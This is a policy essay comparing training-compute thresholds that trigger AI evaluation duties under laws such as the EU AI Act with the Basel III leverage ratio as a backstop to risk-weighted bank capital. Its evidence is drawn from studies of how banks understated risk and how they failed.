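# Compute thresholds beneath AI evaluation duties, compared with the bank leverage ratio

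## Bank capital, training compute and the question of a backstop

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule treats the model or its developer differently. Lawmakers use these thresholds to decide when more detailed duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, which means testing what it can do or tends to do. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

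Bank regulators also use a crude measure and a refined one. Their main capital rules weight each asset a bank holds by its risk. The leverage ratio sits beneath those rules and compares a bank's capital with its total exposure, without adjusting for risk. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee of supervisors that wrote the rule, calls it a "backstop" in its *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017), meaning a simple requirement that limits the damage when a more refined one fails. Evaluations also fail, which raises the question of whether a compute threshold protects against their errors as the leverage ratio protects against errors in risk weights.

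### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its assets, mostly loans and bonds, with money from two sources. Most comes from depositors and other lenders, whom the bank must repay in full. The rest, called capital, comes from shareholders, who are owed no fixed repayment. The bank lends out capital like its other funding rather than setting it aside as cash. When borrowers default, shareholders bear the loss first, so a bank with $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital can lose $5 billion and still repay everyone else, but a $6 billion loss would make it insolvent. The relevant measure here is Tier 1 capital, which consists of shareholders' funds and similar instruments that absorb losses while the bank keeps operating.

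The simplest capital rule would require banks to hold capital equal to a fixed share of all their assets. A loan to a shaky start-up would then need no more capital than a loan to the government, and since the start-up pays more interest, banks would have an incentive to lend to start-ups. Risk weighting is meant to address this. The regulator multiplies each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk, adds up the results to get risk-weighted assets, and sets the capital requirement as a percentage of that total. The blog bankregblog, in *The leverage ratio, holistically*, explains that the capital funding an asset varies with the asset's riskiness under a risk-weighted rule but not under a leverage rule.

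Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets. It holds $60 billion of government bonds at a risk weight of zero, $30 billion of mortgage securities with a government-backed guarantee at 20%, and $10 billion of business loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 6 + 10 = $16 billion. With $2 billion of Tier 1 capital, it reports a ratio of 12.5%, about twice the Basel III minimum of 6%. But it borrowed the other $98 billion, so a 2% fall in the value of its assets would leave nothing for shareholders. A bank can therefore look safe on its risk-weighted ratio while being highly leveraged, even if all its reported figures are accurate.

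Something similar happened across the banking system before 2008, when, according to BIS, many banks built up excessive leverage while their risk-based ratios still looked strong. When they had to shrink at the height of the crisis, they set off a spiral of losses and scarcer credit. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) likewise observes that the capital reported by individual institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble. It adds that banking authorities have since turned against banks' internal models and towards simple buffers.

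Risk weights can also reflect one risk accurately and leave out another. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that prefers the leverage ratio to risk weighting, cites Silicon Valley Bank and Silvergate, which failed in March 2023. Both held large amounts of Treasury bonds and guaranteed mortgage securities. Those assets carry zero or low weights because the borrower is very unlikely to default, but their prices still fall when interest rates rise, and the banks had not hedged against that. The example is a fair criticism of risk weights but a weaker argument for the leverage ratio, because accounting rules let Silicon Valley Bank carry most of its bonds at cost, which kept the losses out of its capital on either measure.

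### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations executed during training, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). People easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations the chip can execute per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

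For a language model, two numbers from the training plan are enough for a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change in response takes roughly four more.

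A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That equals about 190,000 A100s running at their full rated speed for a week. Real training runs never reach that speed, so they would need considerably more chips. The example is close in size to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in 2024. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed that year, which they call optimistic, the computation alone would cost about $25 million.

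The same arithmetic reproduces an official figure. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another example in the article estimates compute from hardware use, with 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips giving 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That works out to about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly half the H100's theoretical peak. An estimate from hardware therefore requires an assumption about how heavily the chips were used, which the formula does not need.

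Which compute to count is open to some debate. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the single large run that uses most of the compute, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1%. They wrote in 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler do not think the details of the method matter much while the compute behind leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% measurement error amounts to less than two months of growth.

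Training compute matters to a regulator because it is loosely linked to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler make this argument but concede that each step is imperfect, so that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". However, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without looking inside the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this ease of identifying models in advance as the main reason that legal frameworks rely on compute.

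### Testing a model

Some evaluations are exams, such as the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Others are closer to security tests. Specialists spend days trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or they give the model tools and watch how it uses them.

All of them need at least a working version of the model, so their results come months after a compute estimate. They also need people to design a test for each danger of interest and experts in the field to judge the output, often with whatever access the developer will grant. When the developer changes the model, evaluators may have to repeat part of the work. Compute is a single quantity, but finding out what a model can do means answering an open-ended list of questions, and the benchmarks for some of them become less useful as models improve.

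The results are also less certain than they look. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may be incapable or may have been prompted badly. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who skips them may therefore be testing a much weaker system than the one users or attackers will eventually have. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that evaluations will identify many capabilities before release but miss some, especially in models larger than any before.

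Even a perfect capability test would not measure risk directly, because capability is only a stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable, whereas older safety fields use the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "even further removed from risk" than capability. Evaluations therefore resemble the risk weights in bank capital rules, in that both are the more refined measure but are still estimates that can be badly wrong.

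### Minimum requirements and scope tests

A rule can use a crude number in two ways. The number can set a minimum requirement that applies regardless of the results of a risk assessment, or it can serve as a scope test, which determines who is subject to a set of duties without adding any other requirement.

Banking uses both minimum requirements and scope tests. The leverage ratio is a minimum requirement. At 3%, the invented bank above would need about $3 billion of Tier 1 capital against its $100 billion of assets, regardless of their risk weights, and it would be $1 billion short. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026) catalogues the asset-size thresholds that serve as scope tests in American financial law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards to banks with more than $50 billion of assets, and Congress later replaced that threshold with ones at $100 billion and $250 billion.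 A bank that grows past such a threshold takes on heavier duties without having broken a rule, and any regulatory effect comes from those duties.

Zywicki, writing for a think tank that takes some industry money, criticises these thresholds mainly because banks slow their growth to stay under them, or merge to spread the cost of crossing them. He also notes that size is a poor guide to risk. Critics of compute thresholds have made similar complaints.

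A backstop and a trigger for scrutiny have different effects when the refined measure is wrong. Suppose a supervisor badly underestimates the risk of a bank's bonds. A leverage ratio still requires the same capital as before, which limits the consequences of the mistake. An asset-size threshold may have been the reason the supervisor examined the bonds, but it offers no protection once the supervisor has reached the wrong answer. The corresponding case for AI is a dangerous model that passes its evaluations. Its developer's remaining duties then depend on what each law requires on the basis of training compute alone.

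### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have applied ideas from bank regulation to AI, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of compute thresholds with the leverage ratio. The closest work is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which translates six parts of the Basel III framework into AI terms. The leverage ratio is not among the six, but compute appears in the counterpart to risk-weighted assets. Mehta multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between zero and one, for how autonomously the model acts and how widely it reaches, and calls the product "Effective Compute-at-Risk". With an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.1, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model would score 1.8 × 10^24.

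Raw compute here corresponds to a bank's unweighted assets. A counterpart to the leverage ratio would use raw compute alone and ignore both factors. Mehta does not propose this, but he recognizes the danger it would address. A very capable model in a sealed environment has almost no reach and would score close to zero, so he sets a minimum reach factor for models above a capability threshold. That minimum depends on someone measuring capability correctly. Elsewhere he compares the AI Act's class of systemic-risk models to the special tier of rules for the largest global banks.

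Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, also favours a risk-weighted approach. He proposes tradable permits for training compute, with independent evaluations raising or lowering the number of permits a developer needs, and compares the trade-offs to those of risk-weighted bank capital. A former trader's forum post, *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, proposes that AI companies hold money in reserve, from 1–3% of token revenue for narrow systems with formally verified outputs to 20–35% or more for powerful opaque ones. Other works draw on the institutions of financial regulation rather than its capital rules. *Scaling and sustaining standards* studies how countries came to agree on the Basel Accords, and *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded self-regulator. Heim and Koessler cite two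 precedents for compute thresholds, the contamination levels that trigger a fuller environmental assessment and the 45 million monthly users that bring an online platform under stricter EU rules.

This comparison therefore draws on two literatures that have had little to do with each other, and Mehta's own caveats apply to it. AI has no lender of last resort, and its capabilities can change within weeks, whereas credit cycles take years. He also warns that capability has no underlying accounting identity, so auditors have no equivalent of a balance sheet to check. That objection is strong against any rule that rests on evaluations, but weaker against training compute, which chips and cloud providers routinely log.

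## How the leverage ratio works beneath risk-weighted capital

A bank's accounts already contain most of the figures that the leverage ratio needs. The current international standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Leverage ratio*, divides capital by total exposure:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure measure

Banks must keep the result at 3% or higher at all times. The Committee's standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

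The Committee gives two purposes for the ratio. The first is to restrict the build-up of leverage across the banking sector, so that banks do not all have to shed assets at once and damage the wider economy. The second is to reinforce the risk-based requirements with a simple measure that ignores risk. The first purpose applies even to a bank whose risk weights are accurate, since only the second concerns mistakes in those weights.

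The 3% minimum was demanding when the Committee first proposed it. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, large banks had an average leverage ratio of 2.8% in 2009. By the end of 2016 the average was 5.8%.

### Capital and exposure

Tier 1 capital consists of common equity and Additional Tier 1. Common equity is mainly ordinary shares and the profits a bank has kept. Additional Tier 1 consists of instruments such as perpetual preferred shares, which have no repayment date and rank behind depositors. The risk-based ratio uses the same Tier 1 figure, so the leverage ratio offers no protection when that figure is too high, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

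The exposure measure is the sum of four items, the largest of which is usually balance-sheet assets such as loans and bonds. Banks count these assets at their accounting value minus provisions for expected losses. They generally may not reduce this figure for collateral or guarantees, or subtract what they owe from what others owe them. A loan of 100 backed by government bonds worth 120 therefore counts as 100, the same as an unsecured loan of the same size.

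Derivatives need separate treatment because a contract with a market value near zero today can still expose the bank to a large loss later. The bank calculates what it would cost to replace the contract if the other party defaulted now, adds an allowance for how much that cost could grow, and multiplies the total by 1.4. Contracts under an eligible netting agreement can offset each other, and cash the other party has paid to cover a contract's current value can reduce the replacement cost.

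The third item is securities financing, mostly short-term loans of cash against securities. The bank counts the gross amount the borrower owes it, plus an amount for the risk that the borrower defaults. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) introduced limited netting between loans with the same counterparty.

Finally, banks count promises that are not yet assets, such as undrawn credit lines and guarantees. They multiply each promise by a conversion factor to get its loan equivalent. In 2013 the Committee proposed counting every promise in full, but in 2014 it adopted the factors from the risk-based rules, with a minimum of 10%.

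Suppose a bank has 850 of ordinary assets and 58 of securities financing exposure. Its derivatives would cost 18 to replace, with an allowance of 12 for future growth, so they add 1.4 × (18 + 12) = 42. It has also promised 500 in credit lines that count at the 10% minimum, which adds 50. The exposure measure is 850 + 58 + 42 + 50 = 1,000.

The measure therefore involves more judgement than simply dividing capital by assets. The derivatives allowance and the conversion factors are estimates, and regulators could set them too low. But they mostly estimate how large an exposure might become, and a bank does not get a lower figure by arguing that its borrowers are reliable.

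Banks can still try to reduce their exposure measure. The Basel Committee warns supervisors about structures that move assets off the balance sheet, and about banks that recast themselves as agents in a trade to get more lenient treatment. It lets supervisors impose extra capital charges in response. Banks also normally calculate the ratio from quarter-end figures, so they can reduce their exposures just before the reporting date.

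In exceptional economic conditions, the Committee lets a country temporarily exempt central bank deposits from the exposure measure, but the country must raise the minimum ratio to compensate. If the bank above held 100 in such deposits, its exposure would fall to 900, and the minimum would have to rise to about 3.33% to keep the requirement at 30.

### The larger of two requirements

The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that banks meet their capital minimums at the same time rather than adding them together. The same capital counts towards both the leverage ratio and the risk-based ratio, so a bank needs enough to satisfy whichever requirement is larger, which is called the binding requirement.

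On the risk-based side, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets a Tier 1 minimum of 6% of risk-weighted assets and a further buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 8.5%. For a bank with an exposure measure of 1,000, the two requirements compare as follows:

| Risk-weighted assets | Average risk weight | Risk-based requirement (8.5%) | Leverage requirement (3%) | Capital needed |
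|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 250 | 25% | 21.25 | 30 | 30 |
| 353 | 35.3% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 500 | 50% | 42.5 | 30 | 42.5 |

The average risk weight here is risk-weighted assets divided by the exposure measure. If *w* is that average and *E* is the exposure, the risk-based requirement is 0.085 × *w* × *E* and the leverage requirement is 0.03 × *E*. They are equal when

*w* = 0.03 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 35.3%

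A bank of any size needs more capital under the leverage ratio if its average risk weight is below about 35%, and more under the risk-based rule if it is above that. The invented bank in the previous section has $16 billion of risk-weighted assets on a $100 billion balance sheet, an average risk weight of 16%, so it needs more capital under the leverage ratio.

This crossover depends on counting the 2.5% buffer as part of the requirement. A bank that dips into the buffer may keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and other distributions. If only the 6% minimum counts, the crossover is 50%.

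The leverage ratio limits the capital shortfall when a bank greatly understates its risk-weighted assets, but not when the error is small. Suppose accurate weights would give 500 of risk-weighted assets, so the bank should have 42.5 of capital. If it reports 250, the risk-based rule requires only 21.25, but the leverage ratio raises this to 30 and cuts the shortfall from 21.25 to 12.5. The shortfall would be the same if the bank reported zero. If it reports 400, the risk-based rule requires 34, which is already more than 30, so the leverage ratio has no effect and the whole shortfall of 8.5 remains.

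If 250 is the correct figure, however, the leverage ratio makes the bank hold 8.75 more capital than its risk would justify. The bank can also replace some safe assets with riskier ones without raising its requirement. *Does a leverage ratio requirement increase bank stability?* predicts that low-risk banks may do this until the leverage ratio stops binding, but Grill, Lang and Smith find in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability* that the added capital more than offsets the added risk.

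US banks under the standard framework must have Tier 1 capital of at least 4% of their balance-sheet assets, and larger ones must also meet the 3% Basel ratio, which includes off-balance-sheet exposures. The Congressional Research Service notes that a bank falling short on any one measure is undercapitalised, however good its other ratios are. The bank must then stop paying dividends, restrict its growth and, within 45 days, submit a plan to restore its capital.

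The required level also depends on whether the leverage ratio is used alone. US banks with less than $10 billion of assets that meet certain conditions can skip risk weighting and comply with only a leverage ratio. Regulators set that ratio at 9% in 2019 and lowered it to 8% in 2026, still twice the 4% that applies alongside risk weights. Without risk weights, this crude measure has to be set high enough for risky banks as well as safe ones.

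### The add-on for the largest banks

The largest international banks face a surcharge on their risk-based requirement because their failure would do more damage. That surcharge would weaken the leverage ratio if its minimum stayed at 3%. A bank with a 2% surcharge needs capital equal to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets rather than 8.5%. Its average risk weight could therefore fall to 3 ÷ 10.5, or about 28.6%, before the leverage ratio required more capital than the risk-based rule, which is lower than the crossover for an ordinary bank.

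The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Leverage ratio requirements for global systemically important banks* addresses this by adding half the surcharge to the leverage requirement. A bank with a 2% surcharge then needs a leverage ratio of 4%, and the crossover rises to 4 ÷ 10.5, or about 38%. A slightly smaller add-on, about 0.7%, would be enough to keep the crossover at the original 35%, but adding half the surcharge matches the ratio between the 3% leverage minimum and the 6% Tier 1 minimum.

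The VoxEU column calls the crossover the "critical average risk weight" and argues that regulators should keep it constant across banks and over time. They would then have to raise the leverage requirement whenever they raise risk-based buffers, including buffers that vary with the credit cycle. The column recommends a total leverage requirement of at least 4–5%, partly because research suggests that the best level of risk-based capital is well above the minimum.

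The add-on works as a buffer, so the limits on distributing earnings tighten gradually as a bank's leverage ratio falls. A bank with a 1% surcharge needs a leverage ratio above 3.5% to distribute its earnings freely. At 3.3% it must retain 60% of them, and at 3.1% it must retain all of them. If it also falls short on its risk-based requirement, the stricter of the two restrictions applies.

The United States used a higher add-on until recently. Its eight largest international banks needed a leverage ratio of 5% at the parent company and 6% at their main banking subsidiaries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the leverage ratio was the binding requirement for five of the eight parents and eight of the nine subsidiaries in 2024. Regulators argued that a backstop should not bind so often, and that the requirement discouraged banks from low-risk activities such as trading government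 bonds. A rule finalised in 2025 adopted the half-surcharge formula, which gives 3.5% to 4.25% for the parents, and capped the requirement for subsidiaries at 4%. The Congressional Research Service notes that less capital could make these banks more likely to fail.

### The output floor

Basel III has a second backstop, which applies directly to risk-weighted assets. Banks can calculate these assets with a standardised approach, which uses weights and formulas set by regulators. For some kinds of risk, they can use their own internal models instead, if their supervisor approves. A bank's model can draw on much better data about its borrowers, but it can also understate risk, which benefits the bank by lowering its risk-weighted capital requirement.

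The output floor limits how far the models can reduce the total. Under the Basel Committee's rule, a bank must use the higher of two figures:

risk-weighted assets = max(the bank's own calculation, 72.5% × the standardised calculation)

In an example from the Committee, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76, while the standardised approach gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must use that figure instead of 76. Its Tier 1 requirement, at 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, rises from about 6.5 to 8.6.

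One asset class in the example has a modelled figure of 5 and a standardised figure of 32. The floor applies only to the bank's total, so a bank can use a very low estimate for one class if its estimates for the others are close enough to the standardised ones.

The floor and the leverage ratio can lead to similar capital requirements, though they are calculated differently. Suppose the bank with an exposure of 1,000 uses its own models to calculate risk-weighted assets of 250, while the standardised approach would give 500. The floor raises risk-weighted assets to 362.5, which raises the risk-based requirement from 21.25 to about 30.8. That is slightly more than the 30 required under the leverage ratio, so the leverage ratio no longer binds.

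The output floor and the leverage ratio protect against different mistakes, however. The output floor checks a bank's models against the regulator's weights, so it cannot help when those weights are too low. If the standardised weight on a government bond is zero, 72.5% of it is also zero, but the leverage ratio still requires capital of 3% against that bond.

Countries have introduced the floor slowly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Transitional arrangements* started it at 50% in January 2023 and raised it to 55% a year later, on the way to 72.5%. The *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, describes adoption of the wider 2017 reforms as uneven across countries. Canada implemented its version in 2023 as a continuation of earlier capital floors.

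### Blum's argument about honest reporting

The leverage ratio limits the damage from a false risk figure and may also make a bank less willing to report one. In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) examined rules under which a bank's required capital depends on the risk it reports, and showed that supervisors may need a leverage ratio to get truthful reports if they have limited power to identify or punish dishonest banks.

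The argument assumes that a bank knows its own risk better than the supervisor does, just as an AI developer running its own evaluations knows its model better. The bank also prefers to have less capital, partly because limited liability means its shareholders keep the profits in good years but can lose no more than their investment in a bad one. Economists compare this to owning a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price however far its value falls, because shareholders can in effect hand over a failed bank and its remaining losses to creditors or the deposit insurer.

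A leverage ratio makes that option less valuable, which is one of the two effects Blum identifies. If a bank with 21.25 of capital loses 40, its shareholders bear 21.25 and others bear the remaining 18.75. With 30 of capital, the shareholders bear 30 and others bear 10. Because the ratio forces shareholders to put more at stake, they gain less from understating risk.

Blum's other effect is that a leverage ratio raises the largest penalty a bank could pay, because it increases the bank's net worth. A supervisor cannot fine a bank more than it has, so a thinly capitalized bank has little reason to fear being caught.

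A simplified example, not Blum's own model, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the bank's true risk-weighted assets are 500 but it can report 250. Each unit of capital costs its shareholders 0.08 a year more than a unit of borrowed money, and the supervisor has a 5% chance each year of detecting a false report.

Without a leverage ratio, the false report lowers required capital from 42.5 to 21.25, saving 21.25 × 0.08 = 1.7 a year. To deter the bank, the expected fine must be more than 1.7, so the fine itself must be more than 1.7 ÷ 0.05 = 34. The bank has only 21.25 of capital, so it could not pay a large enough fine.

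With a 3% leverage ratio, capital cannot fall below 30. The false report now saves only 12.5 × 0.08 = 1.0 a year, so any fine above 20 deters it, even though the supervisor is no better at detecting false reports than before. The bank also has 30 of capital from which to pay the fine.

The example also shows the argument's limits. If the chance of detection were 1%, the fine would have to exceed 100, and a bank with 30 of capital would still lie. If it were 10%, a fine above 17 would be enough, and the bank could pay it even without a leverage ratio. The leverage ratio therefore makes a difference only when supervision is weak but not extremely weak. Haritchabalet, Lepetit and Spinassou also tie Blum's result to supervisors with little capacity to audit and punish, and they note that theoretical models disagree about whether combining the two ratios makes banks more stable.

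Regulators could eliminate the gain from lying by raising the leverage requirement to 42.5, but then an honest bank with half the risk would need just as much capital, and the risk weights would no longer matter.

In a later paper, *The Leverage Ratio as a Bank Discipline Device*, Rugemintwari (2011) also finds that a leverage ratio can curb the incentive to understate risk. Wu and Zhao (2016), in *Optimal Leverage Ratio and Capital Requirements with Limited Regulatory Power*, conclude that a risk-weighted requirement that ignores this incentive is never the best choice by itself. Their preferred long-run rule adds a leverage ratio to that requirement.

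All of these arguments concern deliberate understatement of risk. They do not apply to a bank that sincerely believes a bad model, as some did with highly rated mortgage securities before 2008. The leverage ratio still gives such a bank more capital to absorb losses, but it has no deterrent effect because the bank is not lying. The arguments also assume that the exposure measure is harder to falsify than a risk weight. A bank that can hide the exposure itself escapes both requirements.

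Colliard (2015) reaches the opposite conclusion about leverage ratios by looking at the whole loan market. In his framework, banks choose their risk models, and the regulator cannot see whether those models are optimistic. A leverage ratio reduces the supply of loans, which raises interest rates and makes each additional loan more profitable. Since optimistic models let banks lend more with the same capital, the leverage ratio can lead more banks to adopt them, even though it was meant to discourage their use.

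Blum's conclusion seems more persuasive for a single bank facing a weak supervisor, while Colliard's depends on how strongly loan rates respond when banks need more capital. Colliard would instead penalise banks that reported low risk weights and then suffered abnormal losses, as regulators already do with models of trading risk. He acknowledges that this approach needs adjusting when the uncertainty is about rare, extreme losses. A bank that underestimates such losses can look accurate for years, and when they occur it may be unable to pay a penalty.

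## What the leverage ratio has done in practice

Blum and Colliard both base their arguments on models of bank behavior. Evidence on actual behavior improved after 2008, when supervisors began to check whether different banks give the same borrower the same risk weight.

### The same borrowers at different banks

Two banks can legitimately report very different average risk weights, since one may lend to safer customers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tried to separate differences in risk from differences in method. Supervisory data from more than 100 major banks suggested that the mix of assets explained up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights. To study part of the remainder, the Committee gave 32 large banks a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank supplied its own estimates for the borrowers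 to which it already had an exposure, mainly the probability that the borrower would default and the share of the money the bank would lose if it did.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how large the risks were, especially the losses after a default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Such borrowers rarely default, so the banks had little data of their own. Some used expert judgement instead, and some applied figures from mid-sized companies to very large ones.

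To translate this into capital, the Committee supposed that every bank reported a risk-based ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's risk weights with the median for the same borrowers. The resulting ratios ranged from 7.8% to 11.8%, and 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%. Only two of the other ten fell, so most of the outliers had been more cautious than their peers. The calculation adjusts only lending to governments, banks and companies, which makes up about 40% of these banks' risk-weighted assets for credit. The effect would be much larger if the rest of the loan book showed the same deviations, but the Committee advised caution about that assumption.

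The Basel Committee found a similar amount of variation in banks' models of trading risk. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013) described a first test, in which 15 banks calculated capital requirements for mostly simple positions. About a quarter of the variation came from supervisors, who multiply the output of a bank's model by a factor they choose. The second trading report in the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (December 2013) added complex products. Seventeen banks calculated the capital required for one diversified portfolio, and their results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. This time the supervisors' multipliers made little difference. When the Committee imposed common assumptions on one of the main risk measures, including the length of the data history, the variation in that measure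 fell by only about a third.

The Basel Committee also concluded in the December report that floors may not reduce variation between banks if they themselves rely on modelled inputs. For one class of complex credit trades, the rules set a floor under the capital that a bank's model could produce. The regulators supplied the floor's formula, but its inputs included the banks' own estimates of default and loss. The charge underlying the floor varied more from bank to bank than the output of any of the models. A backstop needs a source of information that the refined measure does not use. For ordinary loans and bonds, the leverage ratio has such a source in the bank's accounts.

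None of these exercises identified the right answer. They compared banks with each other, so they could not detect an error that most banks made in the same direction. The Committee also considered some disagreement healthy, because banks that all used the same model might all sell at once.

### German loans and what happened to them

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default on German company loans with actual defaults, using the way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to set capital requirements with their own risk models, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate of default and others whose requirement did not. The bank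 had to produce estimates for both.

Many firms borrowed from more than one of these banks. A firm might have one loan in a portfolio that had moved to the new system and another, at a different bank, in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within the next year, but only the bank whose portfolio had moved could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

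Banks' estimates of default rates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not, for the same firm in the same year. For a typical borrower, that lowers the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. If banks had used observed default rates instead of their estimates, required capital on the model-based loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. Behn and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. The same banks' estimates for other loans, which did not affect capital requirements, did not have the same downward bias.

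Several details suggest that incentives rather than bad luck produced the gap. Banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, so they seem to have recognised the risk when they set prices. Their estimates were lower when they were short of capital. The bias was stronger where the rules let a bank estimate more of the inputs itself, and weaker for the few firms with an external credit rating, which a supervisor could have used to check the bank's estimates.

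The pattern does not look like fraud, however. Estimates for existing loans did not drop when those loans moved to the new system, and the problem lay mostly in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues liken this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. Supervisors had examined every model, and each bank had to show that it had used its model internally for at least three years. Blum's argument assumes that a supervisor can sometimes catch a bank in a false report and fine it, which is harder if no individual report is clearly false.

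The 76% figure gives a rough idea of how much a leverage ratio could help. The bank from the previous section has an exposure measure of 1,000. If it reports risk-weighted assets of 250 when the correct figure is 76% higher, or 440, a 3% leverage ratio closes a little over half of the capital shortfall. If it reports 400 when the correct figure is 704, the leverage ratio adds nothing.

Company lending tends to resemble the second case. In the German sample, company loans that had not yet moved to the new system had an average risk weight of about 62%, far above the roughly 35% at which the leverage ratio starts to bind. The ratio protects a bank against errors in such loans only if the bank also holds enough low-weight assets, such as government bonds and mortgages, to bring its overall average below that level. The German study is strong evidence that risk weights can fail, but weaker evidence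 that a 3% leverage ratio would have contained the failure. It also covers only one country, and its data end in 2012, before the leverage ratio and the output floor applied.

### Predicting which banks would fail

If risk weights contain this much error, a ratio that ignores them might identify weak banks better. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested this in a 2012 speech that BIS republished, using about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. They counted as failed the 37 banks that went into resolution or needed government intervention during the crisis.

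Before the crisis, the banks that later failed had about the same risk-based capital ratios as the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios into one regression, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure. The result held when they added economic growth and credit to the model. An even simpler measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-based ratio.

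Haldane and Madouros's explanation is statistical. The first Basel Accord in 1988 had five risk weights, and a banker could work out the capital ratio with pen and paper. By 2012 a large bank needed several million calculations, many of them based on short histories. A typical credit model used 20 to 30 years of data, which they describe as barely one crisis cycle. A model with so many estimated numbers can fit the past closely and still predict badly. The leverage ratio avoids this problem because it has no risk weights to estimate, although it misjudges many assets by treating them all alike.

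Haldane and Madouros then repeated the test on about 8,500 insured American banks, most of them small and regional, and the ranking reversed. Of these, 442 failed from 2007 onwards. The risk-based ratio was a significant predictor of failure at the 1% level, while the leverage ratio was not significant even at 10%.

They offer two explanations. One is that small banks have simpler assets, so risk weights are easier to get right. The other is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to choose riskier assets. The leverage ratio would then not reflect the differences in risk that mattered most, while the risk-based ratio would reflect some of them. The second explanation is more awkward for anyone who wants to turn a good predictor into a rule, because the large-bank result comes from a period when many of those banks faced no leverage requirement.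 The ratio might predict less well once all of them had to meet one.

Later work supports the distinction between large and small banks. *Predicting bank failures*, by Yang, examines 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-based ratio for large banks, while both ratios were important for smaller ones. The small-bank result is more favorable to the leverage ratio than Haldane and Madouros's, even though the two studies cover much of the same period.

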